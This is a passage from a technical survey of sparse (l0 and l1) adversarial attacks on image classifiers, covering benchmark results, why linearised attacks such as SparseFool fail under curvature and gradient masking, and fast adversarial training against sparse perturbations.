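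| 3 | VFGA, 80.2% | FMN, about 90% | Targeted APGD, 94.8% |
| 4 | PGD-l0, 66.7% | Targeted APGD, 85.4% | ALMA, 92.5% |
| 5 | PDPGD, 39.3% | EAD, 70% | EAD, 90.7% |

As they run, PDPGD and ALMA adjust the balance between changing the class and keeping the perturbation small. VFGA adds random noise to selected coordinates. Targeted APGD tries several rival classes in turn and keeps the best result. For l0 on ImageNet, σ-zero again led with 99.8%, while VFGA succeeded on only 64% of images.

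None of the five leading l0 attacks moves to a linearised boundary. Most use the gradient to choose a direction and then keep the larger changes. The benchmark lists SparseFool but gives no score for it, so its rank is unknown. The leading l1 attacks still use the linear model, but in a smaller role. FMN uses the estimated distance to the hyperplane until it first finds an adversarial example, and l1-APGD derives its sparse steps from the linearised problem inside the box.

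FAB, which does move to the hyperplane, averaged about 68% under l1 on CIFAR-10. This average is low largely because of one of the five networks, whose defence obscures gradients. FAB's original code scored 10% on that network, compared with 91% for FMN and 90% for PDPGD. It still changed the class of 92% of the images, but with perturbations far larger than necessary. Without that network, FAB's average would be 82%, still well below PDPGD's 94%.

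### Combining attacks

No single attack gives the smallest perturbation for every image, so a combination should do better. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) worked out how to divide a fixed number of queries among several attacks, including versions that start from random points or aim at particular classes. Their algorithm starts with no queries assigned and repeatedly gives more to whichever attack raises the average optimality score most per extra query. They chose the divisions using 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others.

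Each combination splits 12,000 queries per image among three attacks. The l0 combination uses 8,500 for σ-zero, 3,200 for PDPGD and 300 for FMN. The l1 combination uses 9,000 for APGD_min, 2,700 for PDPGD and 300 for FMN. APGD_min is a new minimum-norm version of APGD. It sets its first perturbation budget using the distance to the linearised boundary, then adjusts the budget after each success or failure, much as FMN does. Neither combination includes FAB, SparseFool or the Brendel and Bethge attack, because none of these was in the pool that Scionis and colleagues chose from.

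On the 13 test networks, the l0 scores ranged from 92.5% to 99.4% with 4,000 queries and from 98.1% to 99.8% with 12,000. The lowest score in both cases came from a network trained against l0 changes. The average l1 score rose from 97.8% to 98.9%. These scores are relative to the best result of the whole pool, so a few thousand queries recover most of what the pool can find.

At the standard l1 budgets, the 12,000-query combination was at least as strong as AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 test networks and lowered robust accuracy by a further 0.6 percentage points on average. This close agreement suggests that l1 evaluations are levelling off. It is weaker evidence that they have reached the true minimum, because both ensembles rely heavily on versions of APGD and could miss the same adversarial examples. The pool in *Adversarial Frontiers* contains only gradient attacks, and Scionis and colleagues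 warn that it cannot faithfully evaluate defences that obscure gradients. A random search such as Sparse-RS would be a natural addition.

The l0 rankings also come from a closely connected group of researchers. Three of σ-zero's six inventors worked on *AttackBench*, and two worked on *Adversarial Frontiers*. The code for both benchmarks is public, so other groups can check the results and add their own attacks.

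### Why figures from different papers rarely match

The same attack can perform very differently in two software libraries. The original l1-APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in *AttackBench*, but the version in the ART library scored about 26%. ART's version makes five random starts by default instead of one, which uses up the queries before the search reaches small budgets. The benchmark's score for the Brendel and Bethge attack is also unreliable. The attack succeeded on 5% of images against the undefended CIFAR-10 network, which misclassifies about that share without any attack, so the search apparently never began.

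An attack's results also depend on its settings. PDPGD came last among the five l0 attacks on CIFAR-10 in *AttackBench*, but after Scionis and colleagues changed the rule it uses to remove small perturbations, it received more than a quarter of the queries in the l0 combination of *Adversarial Frontiers*.

The amount of computation also varies. In the *σ-zero* comparison, each minimum-norm attack had a nominal limit of 1,000 iterations, but on C1 SparseFool used about 1,400 queries, σ-zero about 2,000 and EAD about 5,700. The original tests of PGD-l0 used only 20 iterations with ten restarts. The same label can also refer to different networks, since C4 is an l1-trained network in *σ-zero* and the network with obscured gradients in *AttackBench*.

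The easiest difference to overlook is the unit of l0, which can be a pixel or a coordinate (one colour channel of one pixel). CornerSearch's median of 2 pixels on CIFAR-10 can contain 6 changed coordinates, and σ-zero's 11 coordinates on C1 can fit into 4 pixels, so the gap between the two results may be much smaller than it looks. The networks also differ, because CornerSearch attacked one without adversarial training. The choice of unit put Sparse-PGD at a disadvantage in the *σ-zero* tests, which counted every changed channel separately, whereas Zhong and Liu's own tests counted pixels.

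## When does the flat approximation fail?

A linearised attack fails when the margin at the end of a step is far from the hyperplane's prediction. Curvature is the obvious cause, and it affects sparse attacks more than dense ones because a sparse step must be longer. Misleading gradients and a poor choice of rival class can also cause failure, even where the boundary is flat.

### Why a sparse step travels further

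Without range limits, the shortest l2 step to a hyperplane has length m/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the l2 length of w. The smallest l1 change moves one coordinate by m/max|w_i|, which is also its l2 length. In l2 terms, the l1 step is therefore longer by the factor

‖w‖ / max|w_i|

The factor is 1 if one coordinate has all the weight and √d if all d weights are equal. The value of √d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. For the two-pixel image at the start, the factor is 1.55.

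Under the flat approximation, two steps of different lengths can produce the same drop in the margin, but the error from curvature grows with the square of the length. If the boundary curves equally in both directions, a step 10 times as long has 100 times the error.

Range limits make the flat approximation less likely to fail because they keep the attack closer to the point where it computed the hyperplane. If no coordinate can move further than u, a total change (l1 length) of T has an l2 length of at most √(Tu). A total change of 5 could have an l2 length of 5 without limits, but at most about 2.2 if no coordinate can move by more than 1, and at most about 0.7 if the limit is 0.1. However, tight limits also force the attack to change more coordinates.

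### A boundary that one coordinate cannot reach

Consider an image with 100 coordinates, all with plenty of room to move. After a change r, its margin is

0.05 − w · r + 0.25‖r‖²

where every entry of w is 0.1. (Here w records how fast the margin falls, so its sign is the opposite of the usual one.) The length of w is 1 and its largest entry is 0.1, so the step-length factor is 10.

The l2 step raises every coordinate by 0.005 and has length 0.05. The hyperplane approximation gives a margin of zero there, but the actual margin is 0.0006, about 1% of its original value. A step of length 0.0506 would reach the boundary.

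Under the hyperplane approximation, raising one coordinate by 0.5 should also be enough, but this raises the margin to 0.0625, which is higher than at the start. No other increase works either, because the margin never falls below 0.04. It reaches that minimum when the coordinate has risen by 0.2, and beyond that point the curvature term grows faster than the linear term falls.

Changing one coordinate can therefore lower the margin by at most 0.01, so an attack must change at least five coordinates, by 0.2 each. The table shows the change needed to reach the boundary when the attack changes several coordinates by the same amount.

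| Coordinates changed | Change to each | l1 size | l2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never reaches it | n/a | n/a |
| 5 | 0.200 | 1.000 | 0.447 |
| 10 | 0.059 | 0.586 | 0.185 |
| 20 | 0.027 | 0.536 | 0.120 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.506 | 0.051 |

If the boundary were flat, every row would have an l1 size of 0.5. With curvature, the smallest l1 change spreads over all 100 coordinates and the sparsest change has twice that l1 size, so minimising l1 is a poor way to find a sparse perturbation. The same effect may help explain why l1 attacks lost so little when Shirian and colleagues capped the change to each coordinate.

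The boundary in this example is a sphere with a radius of 1.95, and the image lies 0.05 outside it. The radius is 39 times that distance, so the surface looks flat on the scale of the l2 step. However, a line through the image along one coordinate axis misses the sphere.

Linearising again does not quickly correct the error. After the step of 0.5, the coordinate that moved has the largest weight, 0.15, but the margin now falls when that coordinate decreases. The next l1 step therefore moves it back to 0.08. After these two steps, the margin has fallen only from 0.05 to 0.043. An attack that moved each coordinate by at most 0.2 per step would reach the boundary in five steps.

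The direction of the curvature matters too. If the last term of the margin were −0.25‖r‖², the boundary would bend towards the image, and raising one coordinate by 0.29 would be enough to cross it. An attack based on the hyperplane would raise it by 0.5, which would succeed but change the image more than necessary. Most boundaries measured near natural images bend away from the image, which is the harder case for a sparse attack.

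### Why does SparseFool fail on some flatter networks?

Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training flattens the boundary, which should make linearised attacks more accurate. Yet in Croce and Hein's tests, SparseFool's worst l1 result was on an MNIST network adversarially trained against l-infinity changes. This network classifies 98.5% of unaltered images correctly. With an l1 budget of 12.5, SparseFool lowered its accuracy only to 96.4%, while FAB lowered it to 35.6% with one start and to 0.5% with 100 starts.

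The pattern does not always hold for adversarially trained networks. Attacks on robust networks need larger budgets, so a fair comparison uses budgets at which each network is about equally hard to attack. For each network, the table uses a budget tested by Croce and Hein at which a single start of FAB left robust accuracy near 15%, or the closest available.

| Network | l1 budget | SparseFool | FAB, one start |
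|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 6 | 45.6% | 17.0% |
| CIFAR-10, against l-infinity | 12.5 | 34.9% | 13.7% |
| CIFAR-10, against l2 | 15 | 37.0% | 16.0% |
| Restricted ImageNet, normal training | 38 | 65.0% | 13.6% |
| Restricted ImageNet, against l-infinity | 100 | 49.2% | 14.6% |
| Restricted ImageNet, against l2 | 250 | 60.0% | 22.8% |
| MNIST, normal training | 10 | 43.8% | 15.2% |
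| MNIST, against l2 | 20 | 60.8% | 15.2% |
| MNIST, against l-infinity | 12.5 | 96.4% | 35.6% |

On CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, SparseFool trails FAB by less on the adversarially trained networks than on the normally trained ones, as expected if flatter boundaries help SparseFool. MNIST is the only dataset where adversarial training widens the gap.

SparseFool also did poorly in the *σ-zero* experiments even without adversarial training. When Cinà and colleagues ran it on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, it succeeded on only 57% of images, and the median number of coordinates it changed was 3,072, which is all of them. It did about equally badly on a network trained against l-infinity changes.

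A software problem could be part of the reason, though nobody has shown that one occurred. The solver published by Modas and colleagues stops when the distance to the hyperplane is exactly zero, which rounding errors can prevent. A program that followed this literally might make negligible changes to every remaining coordinate. That would explain a count of 3,072, but not why the attack failed completely on 43% of images.

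SparseFool's difficulty with the MNIST network trained against l-infinity changes still needs explaining. A greater distance to the boundary is not the cause, at least under l1, since FAB's successful perturbations had an average l1 size of 3.4 on this network and 6.0 on the normally trained one. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training doubled or nearly tripled the average size, and SparseFool still worked.

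Overshoot is also too small to explain SparseFool's result on the MNIST network. SparseFool's default λ of 3 should inflate its perturbations on every network. On the three CIFAR-10 networks, SparseFool seems to need about 1.8 to 2.3 times the l1 size that a single start of FAB needs, based on interpolation between the tested budgets. Overshoot could account for much of that difference. On the MNIST network, however, 100 starts of FAB broke over 40% of images with a budget of 2.5, while SparseFool broke only about 2% with three times that budget.

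SparseFool does not move back towards the original image, which probably weakens the attack on every network. Pulling the attack back helped on this same network in Croce and Hein's l-infinity test, but without a similar test under l1, we don't know how much of the gap comes from the lack of this step.

Limits on pixel values alone cannot explain the gap, because both attacks solve the l1 problem within those limits. The limits might still affect the step in which SparseFool uses DeepFool to find a boundary point. DeepFool's formula ignores them, and most MNIST pixels are already at one end of their range, so many of the changes it proposes are impossible.

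The strongest clue is DeepFool's poor performance on this network, where its successful l2 perturbations had an average length of 4.95, compared with 1.12 for FAB. On the other five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, DeepFool's average was at most 1.4 times FAB's. SparseFool computes its hyperplane at the point that DeepFool finds. If that point is more than four times as far away as it needs to be, the hyperplane may approximate a part of the boundary that is mostly irrelevant to the shortest sparse change.

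This explanation is an inference, because the DeepFool and SparseFool results come from separate runs. Replacing DeepFool with the l2 version of FAB inside SparseFool, and changing nothing else, would test it directly.

FAB also relies on hyperplanes, so its success shows that SparseFool fails partly because of how it uses them. But FAB needed many restarts to fool the network on nearly all the images. When FAB started from the original image, the hyperplanes often led it to a poor solution, which suggests that this network's gradients are also a problem.

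### When the gradient is at fault

A boundary can be flat even when the margin is far from linear. Suppose that moving a distance t straight towards a flat boundary changes the margin to (1 − t)³. The boundary is at t = 1. At the start, the margin is 1 and falls at a rate of 3, so the linear estimate puts the boundary at t = 1/3. Only the distance is wrong, so a line search in the estimated direction would find the crossing, and the ranking of the coordinates would still be correct.

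Saturation does more damage, because it can remove the direction as well. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which PGD usually follows, vanishes when the scores are very large. It is

−Σ p_j × (gradient of the margin against class j)

where the sum runs over the rival classes and p_j is the probability that the network assigns to class j. A margin of 20 against a rival gives it a probability of about two in a billion. In the single-precision arithmetic that most networks use, the probability of the current class rounds to exactly 1 once the margin exceeds about 17. The part of the gradient that comes from the current class's score can then disappear before the rest does, which would leave the attack with a wrong direction even before the whole gradient vanishes.

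Croce and Hein demonstrated the problem on a published defence for CIFAR-10 that replaces the usual training loss. The network had no adversarial training. They ran PGD, with l-infinity changes of up to 8/255, on the original network and on a copy whose scores they had divided by a million. These l-infinity results do not measure robustness to sparse changes.

| Attack under l-infinity | Step size, as a share of the budget | Robust accuracy |
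|---|---|---|
| PGD, original scores | 1/10 | 90.2% |
| PGD, original scores | 1/2 | 90.2% |
| PGD, scores divided by a million | 1/10 | 12.9% |
| PGD, scores divided by a million | 1/2 | 2.5% |
| FAB, original scores | none needed | 0.3% |

Dividing the scores does not move the boundary, so both copies have the same curvature. The fall from 90.2% to 12.9% comes entirely from the loss. The defence's creators knew that PGD on cross-entropy performed badly, and reported a robust accuracy of 31.4% using PGD on their own loss, which was still far too high.

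PGD may still do worse than FAB on the rescaled copy because very small scores make all the probabilities nearly equal. The loss gradient then gives every rival class nearly the same weight, whereas FAB targets the nearest one.

The choice of loss may matter just as much in ordinary benchmarks. In *AttackBench*, Cinà and colleagues compared two versions of APGD on ImageNet. The AdvLib version scored 95.9% for optimality under l2 and 97% under l-infinity, while the original scored 36.2% and 39.1%. The original uses cross-entropy, while AdvLib uses a loss based on ratios of score differences, which does not change when the scores are rescaled. Cinà and colleagues note this difference but did not test it separately, so other differences in the code may contribute.

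Gradient masking is the broader term for gradients that vanish or mislead an attack even though adversarial examples exist. Tramèr and Boneh argued that MNIST networks trained against l-infinity changes mask their gradients under l1 and l2, and the network above fits that description. With an l1 budget of 12.5, PGD with 100 restarts only reduced robust accuracy to 58.7%, while EAD reduced it to 14.6%.

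One possible reason is that the training makes the network insensitive to moderate changes in each pixel. The gradient at the original image describes how the network responds to small changes, but a sparse attack makes large ones. If so, even when the margin is almost linear near the image, the gradient may not help predict what happens when one pixel goes from black to white.

Croce and Hein conclude that FAB does not suffer from gradient masking, because it depends on the gradient's direction and not its size. The argument is convincing for saturation, but the conclusion is too strong for masking in general, since FAB needed 100 starts on the MNIST network and did badly in *AttackBench* on a network whose defence obscures gradients.

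### Aiming at the wrong class

An attack can choose the wrong hyperplane even when its hyperplanes are accurate. SparseFool would do so in the earlier example with "dog" and "ship" because it aims at the class nearest in l2.

Linear estimates can also misjudge which class is nearest. Suppose an attack estimates a distance of 1.0 to one rival class and 1.1 to another. A 10% error in either estimate can hide which is nearer. The attack then steps toward the wrong class, even though each step may be accurate.

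The variant of FAB that targets the highest-scoring rival classes one at a time avoids this choice. In later l2 and l-infinity tests, it almost always produced lower robust accuracy than ordinary FAB on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but ordinary FAB was almost always better on MNIST. The CIFAR and ImageNet results suggest that the nearest hyperplane is often not the best target, although some of the gain may come from running the attack more times.

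Mistakes of this kind are more likely when several rival classes lie close to the image. Paiton and colleagues counted the classes they reached along the 50 nearest perpendicular directions around each test image, and found that adversarial training increased the number in most cases. They also used entropy to measure how evenly the nearby rivals were spread over the classes, with higher entropy meaning a more even spread. Adversarial training raised the entropy for eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes (from 1.41 to 1.98 for deer, for example) and lowered it for birds and ships.

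The normal vector changes abruptly where the boundaries of two rival classes meet. If both boundaries are flat, this corner cannot block an attack, because crossing either boundary changes the class. It can only make the true smallest change shorter than the one computed from a single hyperplane. SparseFool may still change more pixels than necessary there, because it keeps the changes it made for one rival class after it switches to another.

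Rival classes crowded close together could therefore plausibly make robust networks harder for SparseFool to attack, but the comparisons at matched budgets suggest that the effect is small. On CIFAR-10, the dataset Paiton and colleagues used for their counts, SparseFool's gap to FAB did not grow after adversarial training.

### Measuring the error directly

Several studies measure linearisation error, though mostly to improve training rather than attacks. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) defines it as the absolute difference between the actual loss after a step and the loss predicted from the gradient. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) takes the largest such error within a given distance of the input. This maximum is an upper bound on the error for any sparse step within that distance, but it does not show how large the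 error is for those steps.

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) measured a related error on 10,000 ImageNet validation images. It took two random perturbations of each image and a random point on the line between them, then compared the loss at that point with the value interpolated from the losses at the two ends. The average squared error was about 100 times smaller for two robust networks than for a normally trained one, and smallest for the adversarially trained network.

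This agrees with the curvature measurements, but the factor of 100 overstates the difference. Because the error is squared, the error itself differs by a factor of about 10. A robust network's loss also tends to change more slowly, which would shrink the absolute error even if the network were no closer to linear, but an attack depends on the error relative to the predicted change. The perturbations were small and dense, whereas a sparse attack makes large changes to a few coordinates.

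*Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019) comes closest to a measurement along coordinates. For a piecewise linear network, such as a ReLU network, it finds how far one can move in a given direction before leaving the current linear piece. Each piece is convex, so a line segment lies entirely within it if both endpoints do. A binary search can therefore find the greatest distance by checking only whether the same units are active at both endpoints.

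The method extends to a whole l1 ball. The corners of the ball are the points that change a single coordinate by the full radius, up or down, so the ball around a CIFAR-10 image has 6,144 corners. If they all lie in the current piece, the network is exactly linear throughout the ball. An l-infinity ball around the same image has 2^3072 corners, far too many to check.

However, this test is much stricter than an attack requires, because the gradient may hardly change from one small piece to the next. The test shows the region where the error is exactly zero, but not how fast the error grows outside that region.

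No published work seems to measure that growth directly along single pixels. For each image, one could rank the pixels by their predicted effect, push the top one, five and twenty to their limits, and compare the actual margin with the predicted one each time. This would take only one gradient and a few evaluations of the network per image.

### Signs that an attack has failed

One way to check the flat approximation during an attack is to divide the actual drop in the margin by the predicted drop after each step. A ratio near 1 means that the approximation was accurate over that step, and a negative ratio means that the step raised the margin. The check should use the margin rather than the cross-entropy loss, which can be strongly curved even when the margin is linear.

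Shortening the step helps to separate curvature from a bad gradient. These are the results for one coordinate in the 100-coordinate example:

| Step | Predicted drop | Actual drop | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0500 | −0.0125 | −0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.0250 | 0.0094 | 0.38 |
| 0.125 | 0.0125 | 0.0086 | 0.69 |
| 0.0625 | 0.0063 | 0.0053 | 0.84 |

If the problem is smooth curvature, halving the step halves the ratio's distance from 1, and shorter steps or more frequent linearisation will help. If the ratio stays far from 1 for tiny steps, the gradient is probably wrong, for example because a defence adds randomness or a processing step without a useful derivative. If the gradient is zero, the network or the loss has saturated.

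Large gains from restarts also suggest that the flat approximation is failing. On the MNIST network trained against l-infinity changes, PGD with an l2 budget of 3 left robust accuracy at 59.8% after one start, 29.6% after 10 and 13.4% after 100. Results that are still falling this fast cannot be close to the true value, and FAB reduced robust accuracy to 0%.

However, an attack can still be weak when extra restarts barely improve it. On the CIFAR-10 network trained against l-infinity changes, PGD with an l1 budget of 20 reduced robust accuracy to 32.9% with one start and 32.8% with 100. FAB reduced it to 3.8% with a single start, and EAD reduced it to 0.9%. All of PGD's restarts shared the same weakness, probably a step that changed too many coordinates at once.

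A larger budget should also make an attack more successful. In SparseFool's failure on MNIST, however, raising the l1 budget fivefold, from 2.5 to 12.5, lowered robust accuracy only from 96.8% to 96.4%. With no limit on the size of the change, a working attack should succeed on essentially every image, and Cinà and colleagues treat a lower success rate as a sign that the attack was applied incorrectly.

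If a gradient-free attack does better than a gradient attack within the same budget, the gradient attack has missed some adversarial examples. The cause may be misleading gradients or a slow search, and a longer run can help tell them apart. Cinà and colleagues ran longer attacks on M2, the MNIST network where Sparse-RS had far outdone Sparse-PGD. Five times as many iterations raised the success rate of the better version of Sparse-PGD from 67.9% to 83.9%. The gradients were evidently useful, but the search was slow to find the right coordinates.

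The gradient-free attack must also run for long enough. On the CIFAR-10 network C1, Sparse-RS trailed σ-zero in the shorter runs but led by 82.9% to 80.9% when both attacks had five times as much computation. On the adversarially trained ImageNet transformer, which has far more coordinates to search, Sparse-RS was still well behind in the longer runs, at 48.8% compared with 77.3% for 100 coordinates. A random search doing worse than a gradient attack is therefore weak evidence that the gradients are sound, especially on large images.

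An attack can fail because its code is faulty, so it is worth trying a second implementation before attributing the failure to the geometry. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), which draws lessons from *AttackBench*, lists recurring faults in the standard libraries. DeepFool matters here because SparseFool depends on it. In *AttackBench*, the Foolbox and ART versions of DeepFool were among the five worst l2 attacks on CIFAR-10, and the TorchAttacks version could crash while processing a batch of images.

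## What happens when networks are trained against sparse attacks?

Adversarial training runs an attack at every training step, so a network can remain vulnerable to perturbations that the attack misses. Tramèr and Boneh explain that training on a weak attack gives no robustness, but the strongest attacks, which solve an optimisation problem for each image, take too long. The fastest option is an attack that takes a single linearised step to approximate the worst perturbation within the budget. This approximation is reasonable only if the loss stays close to linear over the whole step.

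### When one step is enough

For a linear classifier, a single attack step gives the exact worst case. Ignoring range limits, this step lowers the margin by ε times the dual norm of the weights, where ε is the attack budget. In *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2025) use this formula to train without running an attack. They subtract this amount from each margin and minimise the ordinary loss, which is a convex problem.

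Adversarial training penalises the dual norm of the weights, so training against l1 changes penalises the largest absolute weight, and training against l-infinity changes penalises the sum of the absolute weights. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the l-infinity version behaves like the lasso, a statistical method that sets many weights to exactly zero.

An l-infinity change of 0.1 can lower the margin by up to 0.1 both in a linear classifier with weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and in one with weights (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). An l1 change of 0.1 can lower it by up to 0.1 in the first but only 0.025 in the second. Training against l-infinity changes penalizes both equally, so it does not favor the second, even though the first is four times as vulnerable to l1 attacks. Deep networks are not linear, but a similar effect may help explain why networks trained against l-infinity changes are so weak against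 sparse ones.

In a deep network, a one-step attack is no longer exact, but it takes little computation. Each training update needs two gradients, one for the attack and one for the weights, compared with eleven for a ten-step attack.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Sometimes a network learns to resist the one-step attack used in training but remains vulnerable to stronger attacks, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. *Taxonomy Driven Fast Adversarial Training* (2024) describes one symptom, excessively high accuracy against the one-step attack on the training images, and notes that the mechanism is still poorly understood.

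For example, suppose that after a fraction t of the attack step used in training, the margin is 1 − 6t + 6t². The margin starts at 1 and initially falls at a rate of 6, so the linear prediction for the full step is −5. The actual margin after the full step is 1, so the network classifies the training example correctly. But halfway along, the margin is −0.5, so an attack that took half the step would succeed. Training has made the margin nonlinear along the attack direction without moving the boundary away from the image.

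In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against l0 Bounded Perturbations*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) cite earlier work that found this pattern under l2 and l-infinity, in which the step has the wrong length and the decision boundary becomes distorted. The collapse can take only a few updates. With sparse attacks, the step can also fail by changing the wrong coordinates.

### Training against l1 changes

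Under l1, even training against a ten-step attack may not make a network robust. Croce and Hein trained a CIFAR-10 network against 10-step SLIDE, the attack that moves the top 1% of coordinates, with an l1 budget of 12. At first the network resisted both SLIDE and a 100-step l1-APGD attack. Around the 4,000th update, its robust accuracy under l1-APGD fell close to 0%, although it still resisted SLIDE. They also cite an earlier attempt at l1 training that produced a robust accuracy below 8% at the same budget.

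Moving 5% of the coordinates at each step prevented the collapse but left robust accuracy at only around 50%. Tramèr and Boneh had also seen overfitting with a fixed percentage, so they varied the percentage at random and used 20 steps.

Croce and Hein instead trained a PreAct ResNet-18, a small image network, against 10-step l1-APGD. The network classified 87.1% of unaltered images correctly, and its robust accuracy was 60.3% under l1-AutoAttack. Robust accuracy was 70.6% with a budget of 8. With a budget of 16, it was 50.6% under a single run of l1-APGD.

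The network may still have overfitted slightly to l1-APGD. Five attacks outside AutoAttack together lowered its robust accuracy to 59.7%, even though l1-AutoAttack is usually at least as strong as that combination. The difference is small compared with the collapse under SLIDE, and 59.7% was 7.9 percentage points above the next best network in the comparison.

Croce and Hein hypothesize that SLIDE fails because it always produces perturbations of similar sparsity, so the network is never trained on the rest of the allowed set. l1-APGD adapts the number of coordinates it changes to each image, but it is also a stronger attack, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of varying the sparsity.

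### Repairing one-step l1 training

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, similarly concluded that attacks that move only the top few coordinates are strongly biased towards sparse perturbations. A network can overfit to these and remain vulnerable to denser perturbations within the same l1 budget.

Their method, Fast-EG-l1, keeps the single step but changes its direction. It has two parts:

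1. Move along the gradient itself, changing every coordinate in proportion to its weight. The step has an l2 length of √ε, or about 3.5 for a budget of 12.
2. Project the result onto an l1 ball with twice the budget used for testing.

The projection sets small changes to zero, so the perturbation can still be sparse, but the number of changed coordinates now depends on the image's gradient. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for several training methods.

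| Training method | CIFAR-10, budget 12 | CIFAR-100, budget 6 | ImageNet-100, budget 72 | Hours on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1-APGD, several steps | 55.8% | 42.2% | not reported | 2.58 |
| One step from a random start | 36.3% | 33.2% | 36.6% | 0.76 |
| One step with gradient alignment | 36.4% | 33.2% | not reported | 1.52 |
| NuAT | 48.4% | 36.5% | 45.8% | 1.01 |
| Fast-EG-l1 | 50.3% | 38.0% | 46.7% | 0.67 |

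Fast-EG-l1 had the highest robust accuracy of the one-step methods on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, it took about a quarter as long as training with l1-APGD, but its robust accuracy was 5.5 percentage points lower. Training with l1-APGD reached 55.8% robust accuracy here and 60.3% in Croce and Hein's experiment, so the rest of the training setup seems to matter almost as much as the number of attack steps.

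Much of the gain from Fast-EG-l1 appears to come from training with double the test budget. When Jiang and colleagues trained with the test budget of 12, robust accuracy was only 38.2%, barely above ordinary one-step training. It rose to 48.9% with a training budget of 18, peaked at 50.3% with 24 and fell to 48.1% with 36. Accuracy on unaltered images followed a similar pattern, rising from 69.7% with a training budget of 12 to 76.1% with 24. The new direction may make the larger budget usable, but the published ablation does not separate the two effects.

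### Training against l0 changes

One-step training fails more completely under l0. Zhong and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against one step of Sparse-PGD and tested it with Sparse-AutoAttack, which combines strong gradient attacks with attacks that use only the network's outputs. With a budget of 20 pixels, robust accuracy was 0.0%. Letting the training attack change 40 or 120 pixels did not prevent this failure.

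The training perturbations were scaled down to test whether their size was the only problem. The table shows the accuracy of the network trained with a budget of 20 pixels.

| Share of the perturbation applied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (unaltered image) | 77.5% |
| 0.2 | 69.1% |
| 0.4 | 80.4% |
| 0.6 | 88.0% |
| 0.8 | 90.2% |
| 1.0 | 90.4% |

Scaling the perturbation to a fifth of its size lowered accuracy by about eight points, so only a few images had the dip from the earlier example, yet Sparse-AutoAttack still fooled the network on every image. The full perturbation made the network more accurate than it was on unaltered images. The attack that produces this perturbation uses the correct class to compute its step, so the network may have learned to recognise that class from the altered pixels.

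Zhong and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the attack's choice of pixels. On networks trained with 20-step attacks, one-step Sparse-PGD and Sparse-AutoAttack picked almost completely different pixels. This fits the geometry of sparse attacks, because a one-step attack ranks all the pixels using the gradient at one point, but pushing a few of them across their range can change the ranking of the rest.

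A larger training budget helps the attack include more of the right pixels. With a budget of 120 pixels, however, training became unstable and accuracy on unaltered images fell to 32.5%.

Of eight existing remedies for catastrophic overfitting tested, five left robust accuracy at or near zero, and two reached only 8.9% and 14.1%. The eighth, NuAT, which penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images, reached 51.9%. Ordinary 20-step training with a similar penalty reached 61.7%.

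### A craggy loss

Zhong and colleagues also argue that the l0 adversarial loss is more "craggy" than its l1, l2 and l-infinity counterparts. Cragginess is a different property from local linearity because it concerns how the loss changes as training adjusts the network's weights, not how it changes with the input.

The adversarial loss is the loss at the worst allowed perturbation, and a small update to the weights can change which perturbation is worst. Suppose perturbing pixel A raises the loss slightly more than perturbing pixel B. Training reduces the effect of A, and B becomes the worst pixel. The gradient for the next update is then computed with B perturbed instead of A, although the weights have hardly changed.

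Their theorem bounds the size of this jump. For two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂, with worst perturbations δ₁ and δ₂, the gradients of the adversarial loss differ by at most

a‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + b‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ + c

where a, b and c are constants that depend on the network. The first term vanishes as the two settings approach each other, but the others need not. The type of attack enters through ‖δ₁ − δ₂‖, the distance between the two perturbations. For the training budgets that Zhong and colleagues list, a short calculation gives the greatest possible l2 distance on CIFAR-10:

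| Type of change | Training budget | Greatest l2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| l0 | 360 coordinates | 26.8 |
| l1 | 24 | 6.9 |
| l-infinity | 8/255 | 3.5 |
| l2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The l0 distance between the two perturbations is largest when they change entirely different coordinates. However, this maximum is only an upper limit on a term in an upper bound, so large jumps are possible but may not occur.

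The measurements are better evidence. Zhong and colleagues moved the weights of trained networks slightly in two directions and plotted the adversarial loss. Under l0, the loss climbed to about 60, even with a training budget of one pixel. Under l1, it stayed between about 1.4 and 2.2, and under l2 and l-infinity it varied by less than 0.2. The networks were trained with one-step attacks, so the roughness of the loss could partly be a result of catastrophic overfitting as well as a cause of it.

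### Smoothing the loss

The remedy changes the training loss in two ways. A trade-off loss adds the ordinary loss on the unaltered image to a penalty for any change the attack causes in the prediction. Soft labels give a little weight to the incorrect classes instead of giving it all to the correct one.

Soft labels reduce a bound on how steeply the adversarial loss can change as the network's parameters change. The bound is proportional to the total label weight of the classes whose probabilities rise between the two parameter settings being compared. That total can be 1 with an ordinary label, but it must be less than 1 with a soft label that gives every class some weight, because the probabilities add up to 1 and cannot all rise together.

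The trade-off loss makes a large difference on its own, as the robust accuracies for 20 pixels show:

| Training loss | One-step attack | 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial loss | 0.0% | 36.2% |
| Trade-off loss | 31.0% | 61.7% |

Smoothing adds 25 points even with 20 steps, so it does more than compensate for weak attacks. Zhong and colleagues report that when soft labels are also used, catastrophic overfitting disappears and the gap between one-step and multi-step training becomes much smaller.

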